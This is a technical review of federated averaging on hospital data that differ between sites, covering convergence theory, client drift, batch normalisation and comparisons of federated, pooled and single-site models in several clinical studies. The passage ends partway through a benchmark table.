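Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, proved that FedAvg can reach the shared optimum on non-IID data if the learning rate shrinks during training. Their proof covers strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have a single lowest point, as in logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They measure the difference between sites as

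Γ = F* − Σₖ pₖ Fₖ*,

where F* is the lowest value of the shared objective and Fₖ* is the lowest loss that site k could reach alone. In the two-hospital example Γ is 0.227, exactly the cost of sharing one value.

After T local steps at each site, the expected gap to the optimum is at most proportional to 1/T. The constant in front grows with

Σₖ pₖ²σₖ² + 6LΓ + 8(K − 1)²G².

Here σₖ² is the noise from using small batches at site k, L is the greatest curvature, and G² is an upper limit on the average squared size of a gradient. Γ reflects differences between hospitals, which slow training but do not prevent it from reaching the optimum when the learning rate shrinks. The last term is zero with one local step and grows with the square of the number of extra steps.

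This limits how much communication local training can save. According to the bound, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy falls and then rises as K grows. Li, Yang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained logistic regression on simulated devices holding different amounts of data. They did not see it on handwritten digits divided equally among 100 devices, and they could not explain why.

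The shrinking learning rate is essential. The same paper constructs a regression problem in which FedAvg with a fixed rate η and more than one local step ends up at a distance from the optimum that is at least proportional to η(K − 1). Mangold and colleagues give a formula for the error when η and K are small. For one parameter and N equally weighted sites it reads

w(FedAvg) − w* ≈ ½η(K − 1) × (1/N) Σₖ (hₖ − h)gₖ / h,

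where w* is the shared optimum, hₖ is the curvature of site k's loss there, h is the average curvature, and gₖ is the slope of site k's loss. If the curvatures are equal, every hₖ − h is zero. If the hospitals have the same optimum, every gₖ is zero.

With ten local steps and a learning rate of 0.005 instead of 0.05, the formula predicts that the two hospitals will settle at 0.892. The exact value is 0.891, much better than 0.713. However, covering 99% of the distance now takes 19 rounds, compared with 4 at the higher rate. One local step per round at the higher rate would take only 15 rounds and end at the right value. It therefore makes sense to start with a high rate, while the model is far from any good solution, and lower it later.

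Mangold and colleagues also found that when sites train on small random batches, FedAvg with a fixed learning rate can settle slightly off the optimum even if all sites have identical data. A small gap between federated and pooled training is therefore not necessarily due to non-IID data.

Averaging can also slow training without making the final result wrong. Patel and colleagues give an example with two parameters and two hospitals, where each hospital's data depend on only one of the parameters, so the hospitals do not disagree about either. When one hospital moves its parameter all the way to the right value, the other returns that parameter unchanged, and the average covers only half the distance. Progress is slower for a small hospital. If its weight in the average is 0.1, each round covers at most a tenth of the remaining distance, so a parameter that only this hospital's data can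 inform needs at least 22 rounds to get 90% of the way. This could easily happen when a model has to recognise something that only one small hospital sees.

### How much harm drift does in practice

Much of the early concern came from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*. They divided three standard datasets among ten simulated participants. When each participant had examples of only one class, FedAvg was less accurate than pooled training by up to 11 percentage points on handwritten digits, 51 on small photographs and 55 on spoken keywords. With two classes per participant, the gaps were about 2, 16 and 15 points.

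The researchers explained this by weight divergence. They trained one model with FedAvg and another on pooled data from the same starting parameters, then divided the distance between the two sets of parameters by the size of the pooled set. They proved an upper limit on this divergence that depends on the label skew at each site,

Σ |Pₖ(y) − P(y)|,

where the sum runs over the classes and P(y) is the share of class y in the whole federation. They called this sum the earth mover's distance. In their experiments, accuracy fell slowly at first and then very quickly:

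| Earth mover's distance | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% |
| 0.36 | 80.9% |
| 0.72 | 80.2% |
| 1.08 | 78.2% |
| 1.44 | 73.8% |
| 1.80 | 44.0% |

The share of positive outcomes in the five ventilator databases ranged from 18% to 46%. Two equally large hospitals at those extremes would each have a distance of 0.28. This comparison is loose because the photographs had ten classes and the ventilator data had two, but it suggests that the well-known losses of 50 points come from splits far more extreme than most hospitals' data. The experiments also tested only label skew.

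Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* that the theory is also too pessimistic. Most proofs assume a limit on gradient dissimilarity, the average squared distance between each site's gradient and the overall gradient. This measure counts every difference as harmful, even if the differences cancel when the server averages the models. In the two-hospital example, the slopes at 0.909 are +0.909 at A and −0.909 at B. The dissimilarity is large, but the slopes cancel, so FedAvg with one local step stays at 0.909, as it should.

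They propose measuring the net effect instead. Every site starts from the shared optimum and trains locally, and the server checks how far the average has moved. With ten local steps, the two hospitals' average would move from 0.909 to 0.772. The researchers call this movement, divided by the learning rate and the number of local steps, the average drift at optimum. On two datasets split by user, one of handwritten characters and one of text from the website Stack Overflow, this drift stayed close to zero as the number of local steps increased, while the limit based on dissimilarity kept growing.

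Zhao and colleagues had tried something similar four years earlier and got the opposite result. They took a network already trained on pooled photographs and continued training it with FedAvg on their uneven split, and its accuracy dropped. The results probably differ because their participants each had only one or two classes, while the people in the other datasets wrote different characters and words but mostly followed the same rules.

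It is unclear which of these a hospital federation resembles, because Wang, Das and colleagues did not test medical data. They also analysed a linear model in which every participant has the same P(y | x). In that model, the average drift shrinks as the total number of cases grows, because random errors in the labels cancel out. But if one of four hospitals consistently calls borderline slides cancer, there is no reason to expect the other three to cancel this out by erring in the opposite direction. The researchers accept that the drift can be large in some applications, and suggest that users may then want personalised models instead of a more sophisticated training method.

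Patel and colleagues also object that a small average drift at the optimum shows that FedAvg will settle close to it, but not that it will get there quickly. In their two-parameter example, the same values are optimal for both hospitals, so the average drift there is zero, but training still takes many rounds. They conjecture that FedAvg has a clear advantage over taking one large step per round only when the sites' curvatures are also similar.

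The theory is still developing. *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (2026) analyzes the method without the earlier requirement of a limit on gradient dissimilarity. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) describes the effect of non-IID data on FedAvg as not fully settled. Most guarantees of reaching the best model assume a bowl-shaped loss, which deep networks do not have. For these networks, the theory is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but it cannot predict how many points of accuracy a hospital will lose.

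### Batch normalisation and mixed scanners

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which cause a separate problem. During training, such a layer normalises each internal signal by subtracting its mean over the current batch and dividing by its standard deviation. The layer also stores running estimates of the mean and variance to use on new patients' scans, which arrive without a batch. FedAvg averages these stored values along with all the other parameters.

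Suppose two hospitals of equal size use different scanners. One internal signal has a mean of 0 at the first hospital and 10 at the second, with a variance of 4 at each. Averaging gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. The mean is right, but the variance across all patients is much larger, because it also includes the distance between the hospitals:

variance = Σₖ pₖ[σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²] = 4 + 25 = 29.

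Here μₖ and σₖ² are the mean and variance at site k, and μ is the overall mean. A typical scan from the second hospital has a signal of 10. During local training, the layer turned this into 0, but with the averaged values it becomes (10 − 5)/√4 = 2.5. With the correct variance it would be 0.93. The later layers were trained on typical scans near 0, so they may respond badly to 2.5.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Batch Normalisation*, point out that the server could calculate the right variance from the sites' means, variances and case numbers. This works only if every site measures its mean and variance with the same model, but by the end of a round the local models differ. In their method, each site measures them on the shared model before local training.

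Correct stored values solve only part of the problem, because each site still normalises its training images with its own batches. *Why Batch Normalization Damage Federated Learning on Non-IID Data?* (Wang, Shi and Chang, 2023) shows that the average of the local gradients then differs from the gradient of pooled training. Ordinary drift disappears if each site takes only one full-data step per round, but this mismatch remains, and more training does not remove it. In tests on photographs with one local step per round, FedAvg did much worse on non-IID data than on IID data. FedProx and SCAFFOLD, two methods designed to limit drift, also did poorly.

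Removing the normalisation layers may not be an option, because FedAvg could not train the same network effectively without them. Group normalisation avoids the problem by normalising each image using only its own values, and FedBN keeps each hospital's normalisation layers at that hospital. If federated training is much less accurate than pooled training, the federation should check which kind of normalisation its network uses before experimenting with the number of local steps.

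### The final layer and common diagnoses

Label skew has its most direct effect on the last layer of a classifier, which turns the features found by earlier layers into a score for each diagnosis. *Robust Federated Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Networks with Unreliable Connections* (2025) separates the effects of labels and inputs by writing a site's gradient as a weighted average over classes:

∇Fₖ(w) = Σ Pₖ(y) gₖ,ᵧ(w),

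where the sum runs over the diagnoses y and gₖ,ᵧ is the average gradient for site k's cases of diagnosis y. Feature shift changes the gradients gₖ,ᵧ, and label skew changes their weights. If 95% of a hospital's lumps are benign, the benign cases largely decide the direction of each step, and local training raises the benign score for everyone.

Averaging does not fully undo this. Suppose 1% of lumps are malignant at a screening clinic and 50% are at a cancer centre of equal size, and malignant lumps look the same at both. Suppose also that a logistic model already ranks the patients well, so only its constant term still has to adjust to how common cancer is. The constant follows the log-odds of cancer, which are ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 at the clinic and 0 at the cancer centre. If both sites train to their own optimum, the average is −2.30, which corresponds to a cancer rate of 9%. The actual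 rate across both sites is 25.5%, with log-odds of −1.07. The averaged model therefore estimates every patient's odds of cancer as 3.4 times lower than a model trained on both sites' data would.

This is the two-hospital problem again, with 9% as the midpoint between two local optima and 25.5% as the shared optimum. AUC would not detect this error, but a calibration check or a fall in sensitivity at a fixed threshold would. Pooled training would still give predictions that are too high for the screening clinic and too low for the cancer centre, because the two sites differ in how common cancer is.

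In deep networks the damage extends beyond the last layer. In the thesis *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026), the features of different classes became more alike as label skew increased, and each class's weights matched its features less well. Zhao and colleagues found that label skew had the strongest effect on weight divergence in the first convolutional layer, which processes the raw image, and in the last layer. Adjusting the final scores may therefore help with calibration, but it cannot separate two diagnoses whose features have become too similar. The extreme case is a site with no examples of a diagnosis, where every local training step can only lower that diagnosis's score.

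### A three-site study of multiple sclerosis

Most of the evidence so far comes from equations and simulated sites. Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, used FedAvg across three real sites to train a model that outlines the brain lesions multiple sclerosis causes. The sites were the drug company Roche, which had scans from an earlier trial, and academic medical centres in Switzerland and Germany. Training lasted 50 rounds, with one local epoch per round.

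An epoch here meant 250 batches at every site, rather than the usual single pass through a site's data, so the German centre, with 28 training cases, took as many local steps as the Swiss centre with 247. In preliminary experiments with more than one epoch per round, performance suddenly collapsed. The researchers suspect that differences between the sites caused this, which is consistent with the theory on long local training, but they did not test the explanation separately.

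Most of the improvement came in the first 10 to 15 rounds. When the researchers extended the training, additional rounds helped some sites and made others worse, so they chose 50 rounds as a compromise. The final model did best on the Roche scans:

| Site | Training cases | Test cases | Dice score | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche trial | 105 | 44 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
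| Swiss centre | 247 | 78 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| German centre | 28 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Precision is the share of what the model marks as lesion that really is lesion. The Swiss centre had the most training data but not the best score, so the amount of data alone does not explain the ranking. The German result is very uncertain because it is based on only ten test cases.

On the Roche scans, a model trained only at that site reached a Dice score of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for the federated model. Both models had trained at Roche for 50 epochs. The federated model found more of the lesions, with a sensitivity of 0.89 against 0.85, but its precision was 0.74 against 0.90. Drift or a real difference in labelling could explain this. If the experts at the other sites included more tissue when they outlined lesions, the federated model would learn to mark more tissue than Roche's experts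 did. The federated model may also have needed more rounds of training.

Pooled training would have helped to separate these explanations, but privacy rules prevented it. The mixed effect of the later rounds does not separate them, because even a successful correction of drift can make one hospital worse off. In the two-hospital example, moving from 0.713 to the correct 0.909 lowers B's loss but raises A's.

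The sites could still have looked for drift without sharing any scans. They could continue training the finished model in two runs at the same low learning rate, one with 250 local steps per round and one with only a few, until both levelled off. If the run with fewer local steps per round reached a clearly lower average loss across the three sites, weighted as in training, drift would be the likely cause. If both runs reached about the same loss, shorter local training would be unlikely to close the gap at Roche, and the sites would do better to compare how their experts draw lesions.

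## Comparing the shared model with pooled and single-site training

Without a pooled model, the multiple sclerosis researchers could not tell how much of the federated model's shortfall at Roche came from federated training itself. A full comparison needs three models tested on the same patients, one each from single-site, federated and pooled training. Pooled minus federated performance is the cost of not sharing the data. Federated minus single-site performance is the gain from taking part. Together they make up the whole benefit of the other hospitals' records:

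pooled − single-site = (pooled − federated) + (federated − single-site).

Either gap can be negative. If pooled training does no better than single-site training at a hospital, the other hospitals' records add nothing there for that kind of model, and a better averaging method is unlikely to help. If pooled training clearly does better than single-site training but federated training does not, the other hospitals' records contain useful information that the federated training procedure is losing.

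Fine-tuning adds two more models to the comparison. A hospital can make its own version of the finished shared model by briefly training it further on its own patients' data, usually with a small learning rate. It could do the same with a pooled model. If researchers compare fine-tuned federated models with a pooled model that was not fine-tuned, they may attribute to federated training an improvement that came from fine-tuning.

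Comparisons also need to report results for each hospital, because federated learning can introduce unexpected imbalances in accuracy, as Ellrott and colleagues warn. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* reports errors by hospital for models that measure the angles of the spine and pelvis. For one angle, the average error at a hospital with few images fell from 16.5° with its own model to 6.9° with FedAvg, close to the 7.0° from pooled training. At a hospital with many images, the error changed little, from 5.9° with its own model to 5.1° with FedAvg, and was 6.9° with pooled training.

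### Six HIV care sites in five countries

*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (Jackson, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared all five kinds of model using the records of 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras and Mexico. Small neural networks predicted four outcomes from information recorded around the start of treatment, such as age, body mass index, immune-cell count and the amount of virus in the blood. Besides FedAvg, the researchers tried FedProx, which penalises a site's model for moving far from the shared one. The table gives the AUC for each outcome, averaged over 250 random divisions of the data.

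| Training | Death within 1 year | Death within 3 years | AIDS-defining cancer within 1 year | Tuberculosis within 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-site | 0.747 | 0.736 | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| FedAvg | 0.757 | 0.736 | 0.846 | 0.774 |
| FedProx | 0.754 | 0.737 | 0.846 | 0.776 |
| FedAvg, fine-tuned | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.841 | 0.781 |
| FedProx, fine-tuned | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Pooled | 0.762 | 0.743 | 0.848 | 0.779 |
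| Pooled, fine-tuned | 0.759 | 0.747 | 0.844 | 0.777 |

(One passage of the paper swaps the cancer and tuberculosis figures. The values here follow its results table.)

Fine-tuned FedProx, which the researchers rate as the best federated method overall, came within 0.005 AUC of pooled training on every task, so keeping the data at separate sites reduced performance very little. But the gain over single-site training was also small, between 0.008 and 0.019, although Jackson and colleagues describe federated learning as "substantially outperforming site-specific models". An AUC of 0.758 instead of 0.747 means 11 more correctly ranked pairs of patients in every 1,000. For death within three years, plain FedAvg did no better than single-site training, and the improvement appeared only after fine-tuning. For cancer, fine-tuning made the federated models slightly worse.

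Results differed greatly between sites, which these overall figures do not show. Haiti had 13,456 of the patients and gained almost nothing on the three tasks for which it had data (it did not routinely record cancer). The researchers suggest that Haiti had enough patients to train a good model alone, and that patients elsewhere may be a poor guide to Haitian ones because Haiti's epidemic is unlike the others, with a much higher prevalence of HIV, fewer treatment resources and different ways of collecting data. FedAvg's weighting probably also contributed. Haiti had 61% of the weight in the average, so the shared model was already close to Haiti's own.

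The two Honduran sites and Mexico gained much more. Only 11 patients died within a year at one Honduran site and 13 at the other. Since a third of the data went to training, each Honduran site's own model had about four deaths to learn from.

The calculation of the overall AUC also affects the comparison. For single-site training, it ranks all the patients together using predictions from separate models. In more than half of the pairs behind the one-year mortality figure, the patient who died and the one who survived came from different sites, so their scores came from different models. A predicted risk of 5% from a model trained on four deaths may not mean the same as 5% from Haiti's model. Some of the apparent gain over single-site training could therefore come from putting all the scores on one scale, and not from ranking patients better within any site. Fine-tuned models share this disadvantage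 to some degree, because each site has its own version.

To find out how much site size mattered, the researchers shuffled all the patients into six groups of the original sizes. Smaller groups generally gained more, as expected, but the gains did not match those at the real sites. One Honduran site gained far more than the other, despite its similar size. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to differences between the sites' patients. With 11 and 13 deaths, chance is also a plausible explanation, and repeating the split 250 times doesn't rule it out because every split reuses the same deaths.

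A second simulation varied how different the sites were. The researchers clustered the Brazilian patients into three groups, then built artificial sites that ranged from identical mixtures of the groups to one group each. FedAvg and FedProx both got worse on all four tasks as the sites grew more different. Single-site models improved on some tasks, presumably because each site's patients had become more alike. In the example the paper plots, single-site models outperformed FedAvg and matched FedProx when the sites were most different. Pooled training generally stayed ahead throughout, so the other sites' records were still useful, but federated training failed to exploit them.

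### Unequal site sizes

Despite Haiti's results, having one dominant site can improve a federation when the sites differ only in size. In *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging*, Kurian, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans from a single research collection, dividing 800 scans among eight simulated sites. With 100 scans at each site, the AUC was about 0.86. With 450 at one site and 50 at each of the other seven, it was about 0.90, close to pooled training. The advantage of the uneven split shrank as the total number of scans grew.

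Differences in site size don't necessarily harm the shared model, because FedAvg's objective weights every patient equally, regardless of site. If each site holds a random sample of the same population, all the local models train toward roughly the same solution. A model trained on 50 scans will often end up far from that solution, but it gets only a sixteenth of the weight in the average, while the model from the site with 450 scans gets more than half.

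This explains why the uneven federation did not suffer. Kurian and colleagues suspect that it did better because the large site trains a good model early and passes it on to the small ones through the average. The amount of training per round may also matter. In one pass through the data, a site with 100 scans trains on 100 scans. In the uneven federation, the average weighted by each site's influence is

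(450 × 450 + 7 × 50 × 50) / 800 = 275 scans.

The uneven federation therefore trains almost three times as much between averaging steps. Giving the equal-sized sites two or three passes per round would show whether this explains the difference.

The researchers kept the proportion of Alzheimer's patients the same at every site, and all the scans came from one collection. If the largest hospital treats different patients from the rest, its weight makes the shared model fit those patients more closely, and the model may perform worse at the small hospitals.

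### Other hospitals where researchers trained all three models

Four more studies compare shared, pooled and single-site training on data from real hospitals. *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) predicts acute kidney injury after heart surgery. *Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population* predicts death within 30 days at all 16 Dutch hospitals that replace heart valves through a catheter. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* uses data from two University of Florida hospitals, in Gainesville and Jacksonville. Burkhart and colleagues, whose event-prediction model lost little accuracy when moved between health systems, also trained that model with FedAvg and on pooled data. They tested it on 12 intensive-care outcomes.

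| Task and hospitals | Single-site AUC | Federated AUC | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, 23 US hospitals | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.856 |
| Death after valve replacement, 16 Dutch hospitals | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Long intensive-care stay, Gainesville | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Long intensive-care stay, Jacksonville | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Intensive-care outcomes, University of Chicago | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
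| Intensive-care outcomes, Northwestern Medicine | 0.794 | 0.790 | 0.802 |
| Intensive-care outcomes, Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.808 |

The kidney study has by far the largest gain. Many of its hospitals had few cases, and five had too few to train their own model. The single-site figure leaves out hospitals without a model, so the 0.056 gain compares slightly different groups of patients. The results for individual hospitals still favor the federated model. For kidney injury of any severity, only one hospital did better with its own model. About half of the total benefit came from the first four hospitals in the network.

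Cao and colleagues had each hospital train a set of decision trees once and share it with the others, rather than using FedAvg. Each hospital then ran all the trees on patients it had set aside and sent the predictions and true outcomes to the server, which trained a second model to combine the predictions. This is easier to organise than many rounds of training, but one line of results per patient does leave the hospital. The loss in AUC from not pooling the data always depends on the federated method used, and averaging the hospitals' predictions instead, weighted by their number of cases, gave an AUC of 0.841, which halves the apparent loss.

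In the intensive-care study, hospitals would have had little reason to join the federation. Pooled training beat single-site training by 0.008 to 0.020, and FedAvg lost all of that gain or more. At Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, it scored 0.014 below the hospital's own model. The researchers also tried FedAdam, in which the server uses the averaged change to calculate a separately scaled step for each parameter. It scored 0.13 to 0.17 below pooled training, and so well below every hospital's own model. A poorly chosen learning rate on the server might produce a failure this large, so the result is weak evidence about federated learning in general.

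All of these intensive-care models were trained for one pass through the data. Single-site models trained for five passes, with some added regularisation, reached 0.801, 0.809 and 0.821, better than the pooled model after one pass. Longer local training therefore helped at least as much as adding two other health systems' records. A hospital with few examples did better using a model that the other two had trained together, but its own model became competitive at roughly 3,000 examples.

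Federated training has also underperformed in other studies. In the ventilator study, it did worse than the local model in all five databases. In *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis*, a study of pancreatic cancer, FedAvg's average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### How many federations are real

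Several reviews have counted how often researchers train across separate institutions. *Federated machine learning in healthcare* (Teo, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found real-life applications in 5.2% of 612 articles published up to August 2023. *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counted 10 deployments among 107 studies up to May 2024. Shi and colleagues reviewed 68 cancer-imaging studies. Half had split a dataset artificially, and almost as many had divided the data by source hospital but trained everything in one place.

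Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, want every abstract to state which kind of study it is. They propose a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation:

| Level | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Trained at one institution |
| 1 | Split one dataset into artificial sites |
| 2 | Gathered data from several sites, then simulated a federation |
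| 3 | Trained across separate institutions that kept their data, with much manual work |
| 4 | The same, with standardised data and automatic aggregation |
| 5 | Trained continuously within live clinical systems |

Real federation begins at level 3. The HIV, kidney and intensive-care studies are all at level 2. This is expected because training a pooled model requires gathering the records in one place, and hospitals that can do that have less need of federated learning. Projects at level 3 can usually compare the federated model only with single-site models.

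A simulation on real hospitals' data is still good evidence about accuracy, because the averaging works the same way on one computer as on twenty, given the same data and settings. It leaves out practical problems, such as hospitals that drop out, prepare their data differently or run into firewalls. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026), in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, tested deployment and accuracy separately. They installed their platform at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia to check its access controls. They measured accuracy in a simulated federation of 25 centres from another study and found it comparable to that of pooled training.

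The German pathology network could train a pooled model because its slides came from public collections. On the colorectal slides, Babendererde and colleagues report a Dice score of 0.754 for federated training and 0.719 for pooled training. They suggest that averaging may have kept the model from overfitting the training slides. With only 12 training cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

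The reviews also criticize the studies' methods. Of the 107 studies Li and colleagues reviewed, only 17 explained how each site had divided its data into training and test sets, and only 12 set aside a separate group of patients for evaluation. The reviewers judged the vast majority unsuitable for clinical use. *Recent methodological advances in federated learning for healthcare*, a review of 89 papers that proposed new methods, likewise found systemic problems that compromised many of them.

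### Reading a reported gain

A federated model's gain depends on which model it is compared with. At Jacksonville, the federated model predicted long intensive-care stays with an AUC of 0.87, which was 0.05 higher than the Gainesville model's and 0.02 lower than that of Jacksonville's own model. The comparison with Gainesville might matter to a hospital that has no model, but Jacksonville should compare the federated model with its own. Researchers also need to tune and train the single-site model as much as the federated one, or it will look worse than it should.

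Performing close to a pooled model is also not enough to show that a federated model is good, because the pooled model may itself be poor. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which tested federated software, reported average AUCs at outside clinics of about 0.53 to 0.60 for federated models and 0.54 to 0.62 for pooled ones. The software reproduced pooled training quite well, but neither model would be much use to a doctor. In the Dutch valve study, pooled training had the highest AUC, but its predicted risks were miscalibrated.

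The choice of test patients matters just as much. A single figure for the whole federation mostly reflects the largest hospitals, and it can mix up ranking within hospitals with ranking between them, as in the HIV study. Each hospital should test all the models on the same set of its own patients, preferably ones treated after the training period. Cao and colleagues trained on operations up to February 2020 and tested on later ones.

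Researchers often report how much a result varies when they split the same data repeatedly. The standard errors in the HIV study, 0.001 or 0.002, are of this kind. They show how precisely 250 splits determine the average for these patients, but give little indication of what would happen with new patients. *Fedflow*, which presents another federated platform, reports an AUC 0.067 lower for federated than for pooled training over 30 splits, with P < 0.001, but the splits share patients, so the P-value also overstates the certainty. *Fedflow* also claims that the federated model "recovers the performance of a model trained on pooled data", which is hard to reconcile with a gap that large.

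Separate confidence intervals for two models do not show how uncertain the difference between them is. In *FedMann*, a two-site study of the blood cancer multiple myeloma, the AUC at one site was 0.689 for the federated model (95% interval 0.55 to 0.80) and 0.70 for the local model (0.56 to 0.81). These intervals are very wide, but both models scored the same patients, so their errors tend to be correlated and the difference between the AUCs is less uncertain than either AUC. The same caution applies to *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality*, a meta-analysis of nine studies by Tahir, Jung and colleagues. The combined AUC was 0.81 for federated training (0.76 to 0.85) and 0.82 for pooled training (0.77 to 0.86). Much of the width of these intervals comes from differences between the studies, which predicted death in very different groups of patients. The reviewers also rated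 four of the nine models at high risk of bias.

Comparing two models requires the uncertainty of the difference between their AUCs. In the HIV study, a third of the patients includes about 300 deaths within a year, which by a standard approximation gives each model's AUC a standard error of about 0.016. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the difference would have a standard error of 0.016 × √2 ≈ 0.023, and a gain of 0.011 could easily be noise. If the errors had a correlation of 0.95, the standard error would be 0.016 × √(2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.005, and the same gain would be about twice its standard error. Researchers can estimate the standard error of the difference directly by repeatedly sampling test patients with replacement and recalculating both AUCs and their difference each time. They should do this for each hospital and for the whole federation, though at a site with 11 deaths the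 interval around the difference will probably be too wide to show whether that site gained.

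## Choosing a training method for hospitals whose data differ

If pooled training clearly does better than FedAvg, another training method may close some of the gap. Many alternatives still produce one shared model but limit client drift, while others give each hospital a personalised model. In the two-hospital example, only personalised models could bring the average loss below 0.227.

### Correcting drift in one shared model

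Shorter local training and a falling learning rate both reduce drift but require more rounds. FedProx and SCAFFOLD are instead designed to make long local training less harmful.

FedProx adds a penalty for leaving the shared model. Site k trains on

Fₖ(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w(shared)‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the parameters and μ is the strength of the penalty. The server then averages the results as usual. With μ = 0, FedProx is simply FedAvg.

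When hospitals A and B run local training to completion, A returns μw/(1 + μ) and B returns (10 + μw)/(10 + μ). The average settles at

w = 10(1 + μ) / (20 + 11μ).

| Penalty μ | FedProx settles at | Average loss | Rounds to cover 99% of the way there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (FedAvg) | 0.500 | 0.688 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.419 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.846 | 0.238 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.902 | 0.227 | 90 |

With a stronger penalty, the result gets closer to the shared optimum of 0.909 but never reaches it. Training also slows, because a site held near the shared model makes little progress in each round. FedAvg with one local step per round reached 0.909 in 15 rounds, so for these two hospitals it would beat FedProx with μ = 10. A deep network may need many thousands of steps, though, and few federations could run that many rounds.

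SCAFFOLD corrects every local step. Each site estimates cₖ, the slope of its own loss at the shared model, and the server averages these estimates to get c. A local step is then

w ← w − η[∇Fₖ(w) − cₖ + c].

Subtracting cₖ removes the pull towards the site's own optimum, and adding c replaces it with a pull towards the shared optimum. At w = 0.909, the slopes at A and B cancel, so c and the corrected step are zero at both hospitals, and the model stays there however many local steps they take. If both hospitals remeasure their slopes every round and take ten local steps, the model covers 99% of the distance to 0.909 in five rounds, whereas FedAvg with ten local steps settled at 0.713.

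The correction is exact only at the point where the sites measured their slopes. If A and B run local training to completion, each round overshoots 0.909 by about twice the previous round's error, and training diverges. The usual version of SCAFFOLD also reuses slopes from an earlier round to save an exchange, so the slopes are slightly out of date. Each correction is as large as the model, and *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* notes that storing them doubles the memory a site needs.

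FedNova addresses a narrower problem, which is that sites often take different numbers of local steps. If site k takes τₖ steps, the server computes

w(new) = w − τ Σₖ pₖ(w − wₖ)/τₖ, with τ = Σₖ pₖτₖ.

FedNova divides each site's total change by its number of steps, τₖ, to get the average change per step. Hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 cases take 120, 60 and 20 steps in one pass with batches of 50. Under FedAvg, a hospital's influence is roughly its weight times its number of steps, which gives the three hospitals 78%, 20% and 2% of the total. FedNova restores the intended weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. If every site takes the same number of steps, FedNova gives the same result as FedAvg.

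*Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts FedProx, which acts on the model's parameters, with MOON, which keeps the features that the local model extracts from an image close to those of the shared model. FedRDN changes the training images instead. Each site normalises them with brightness statistics drawn at random from the whole federation, so the model also learns from local scans rendered in other hospitals' styles.

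### Letting each hospital keep part of the model

FedBN averages every parameter except those in the batch-normalisation layers, which stay at each hospital. In the earlier scanner example, the second hospital would keep its own mean of 10, so its typical scans would still come out at 0. A related method, SiloBN, keeps only the stored means and variances local.

FedPer also keeps some layers local. It shares the early layers, which extract features, and leaves the last layers to each hospital. This suits hospitals that see the same things in an image but label them differently. But a small hospital has to fit its last layers to its own few cases.

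Fine-tuning adapts the whole model after federated training. If A and B start from FedAvg's 0.713 and each take ten more local steps, A ends at 0.427 and B at almost exactly 1. Their average loss falls from 0.333 to 0.046. With enough steps, each hospital would reach its single-site model. That would be ideal in this example, because each hospital knows its own loss exactly. A real hospital with few cases would overfit them if it trained that long, so it has to stop early.

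Ditto trains a personal model vₖ alongside the shared one, by minimising

Fₖ(vₖ) + (λ/2)‖vₖ − w(shared)‖².

Ditto uses the same penalty as FedProx, but each hospital keeps its penalised model for its own patients instead of sending it to the server for averaging. With λ = 1 and a shared value of 0.909, A's personal value is 0.455 and B's is 0.992. A very small λ gives each hospital its single-site model, and a very large one gives every hospital the shared model.

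### Thirteen methods on nine segmentation tasks

*FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of these methods on images from different sources. It groups 27 datasets into nine segmentation tasks and treats each institution, scanner or public collection as a site. Eight of the 13 methods produce one shared model, and the other five are personalised. The table gives average Dice scores as percentages, with each site weighted equally.

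| Task | Sites | Single-site | FedAvg | FedProx | FedBN | FedRDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal vessels | 6 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 73.1 |
| Prostate, MRI | 6 | 79.4 | 84.1 | 84.0 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| Breast cancer, slides | 3 | 71.5 | 66.8 | 66.3 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Breast tumours, ultrasound | 4 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
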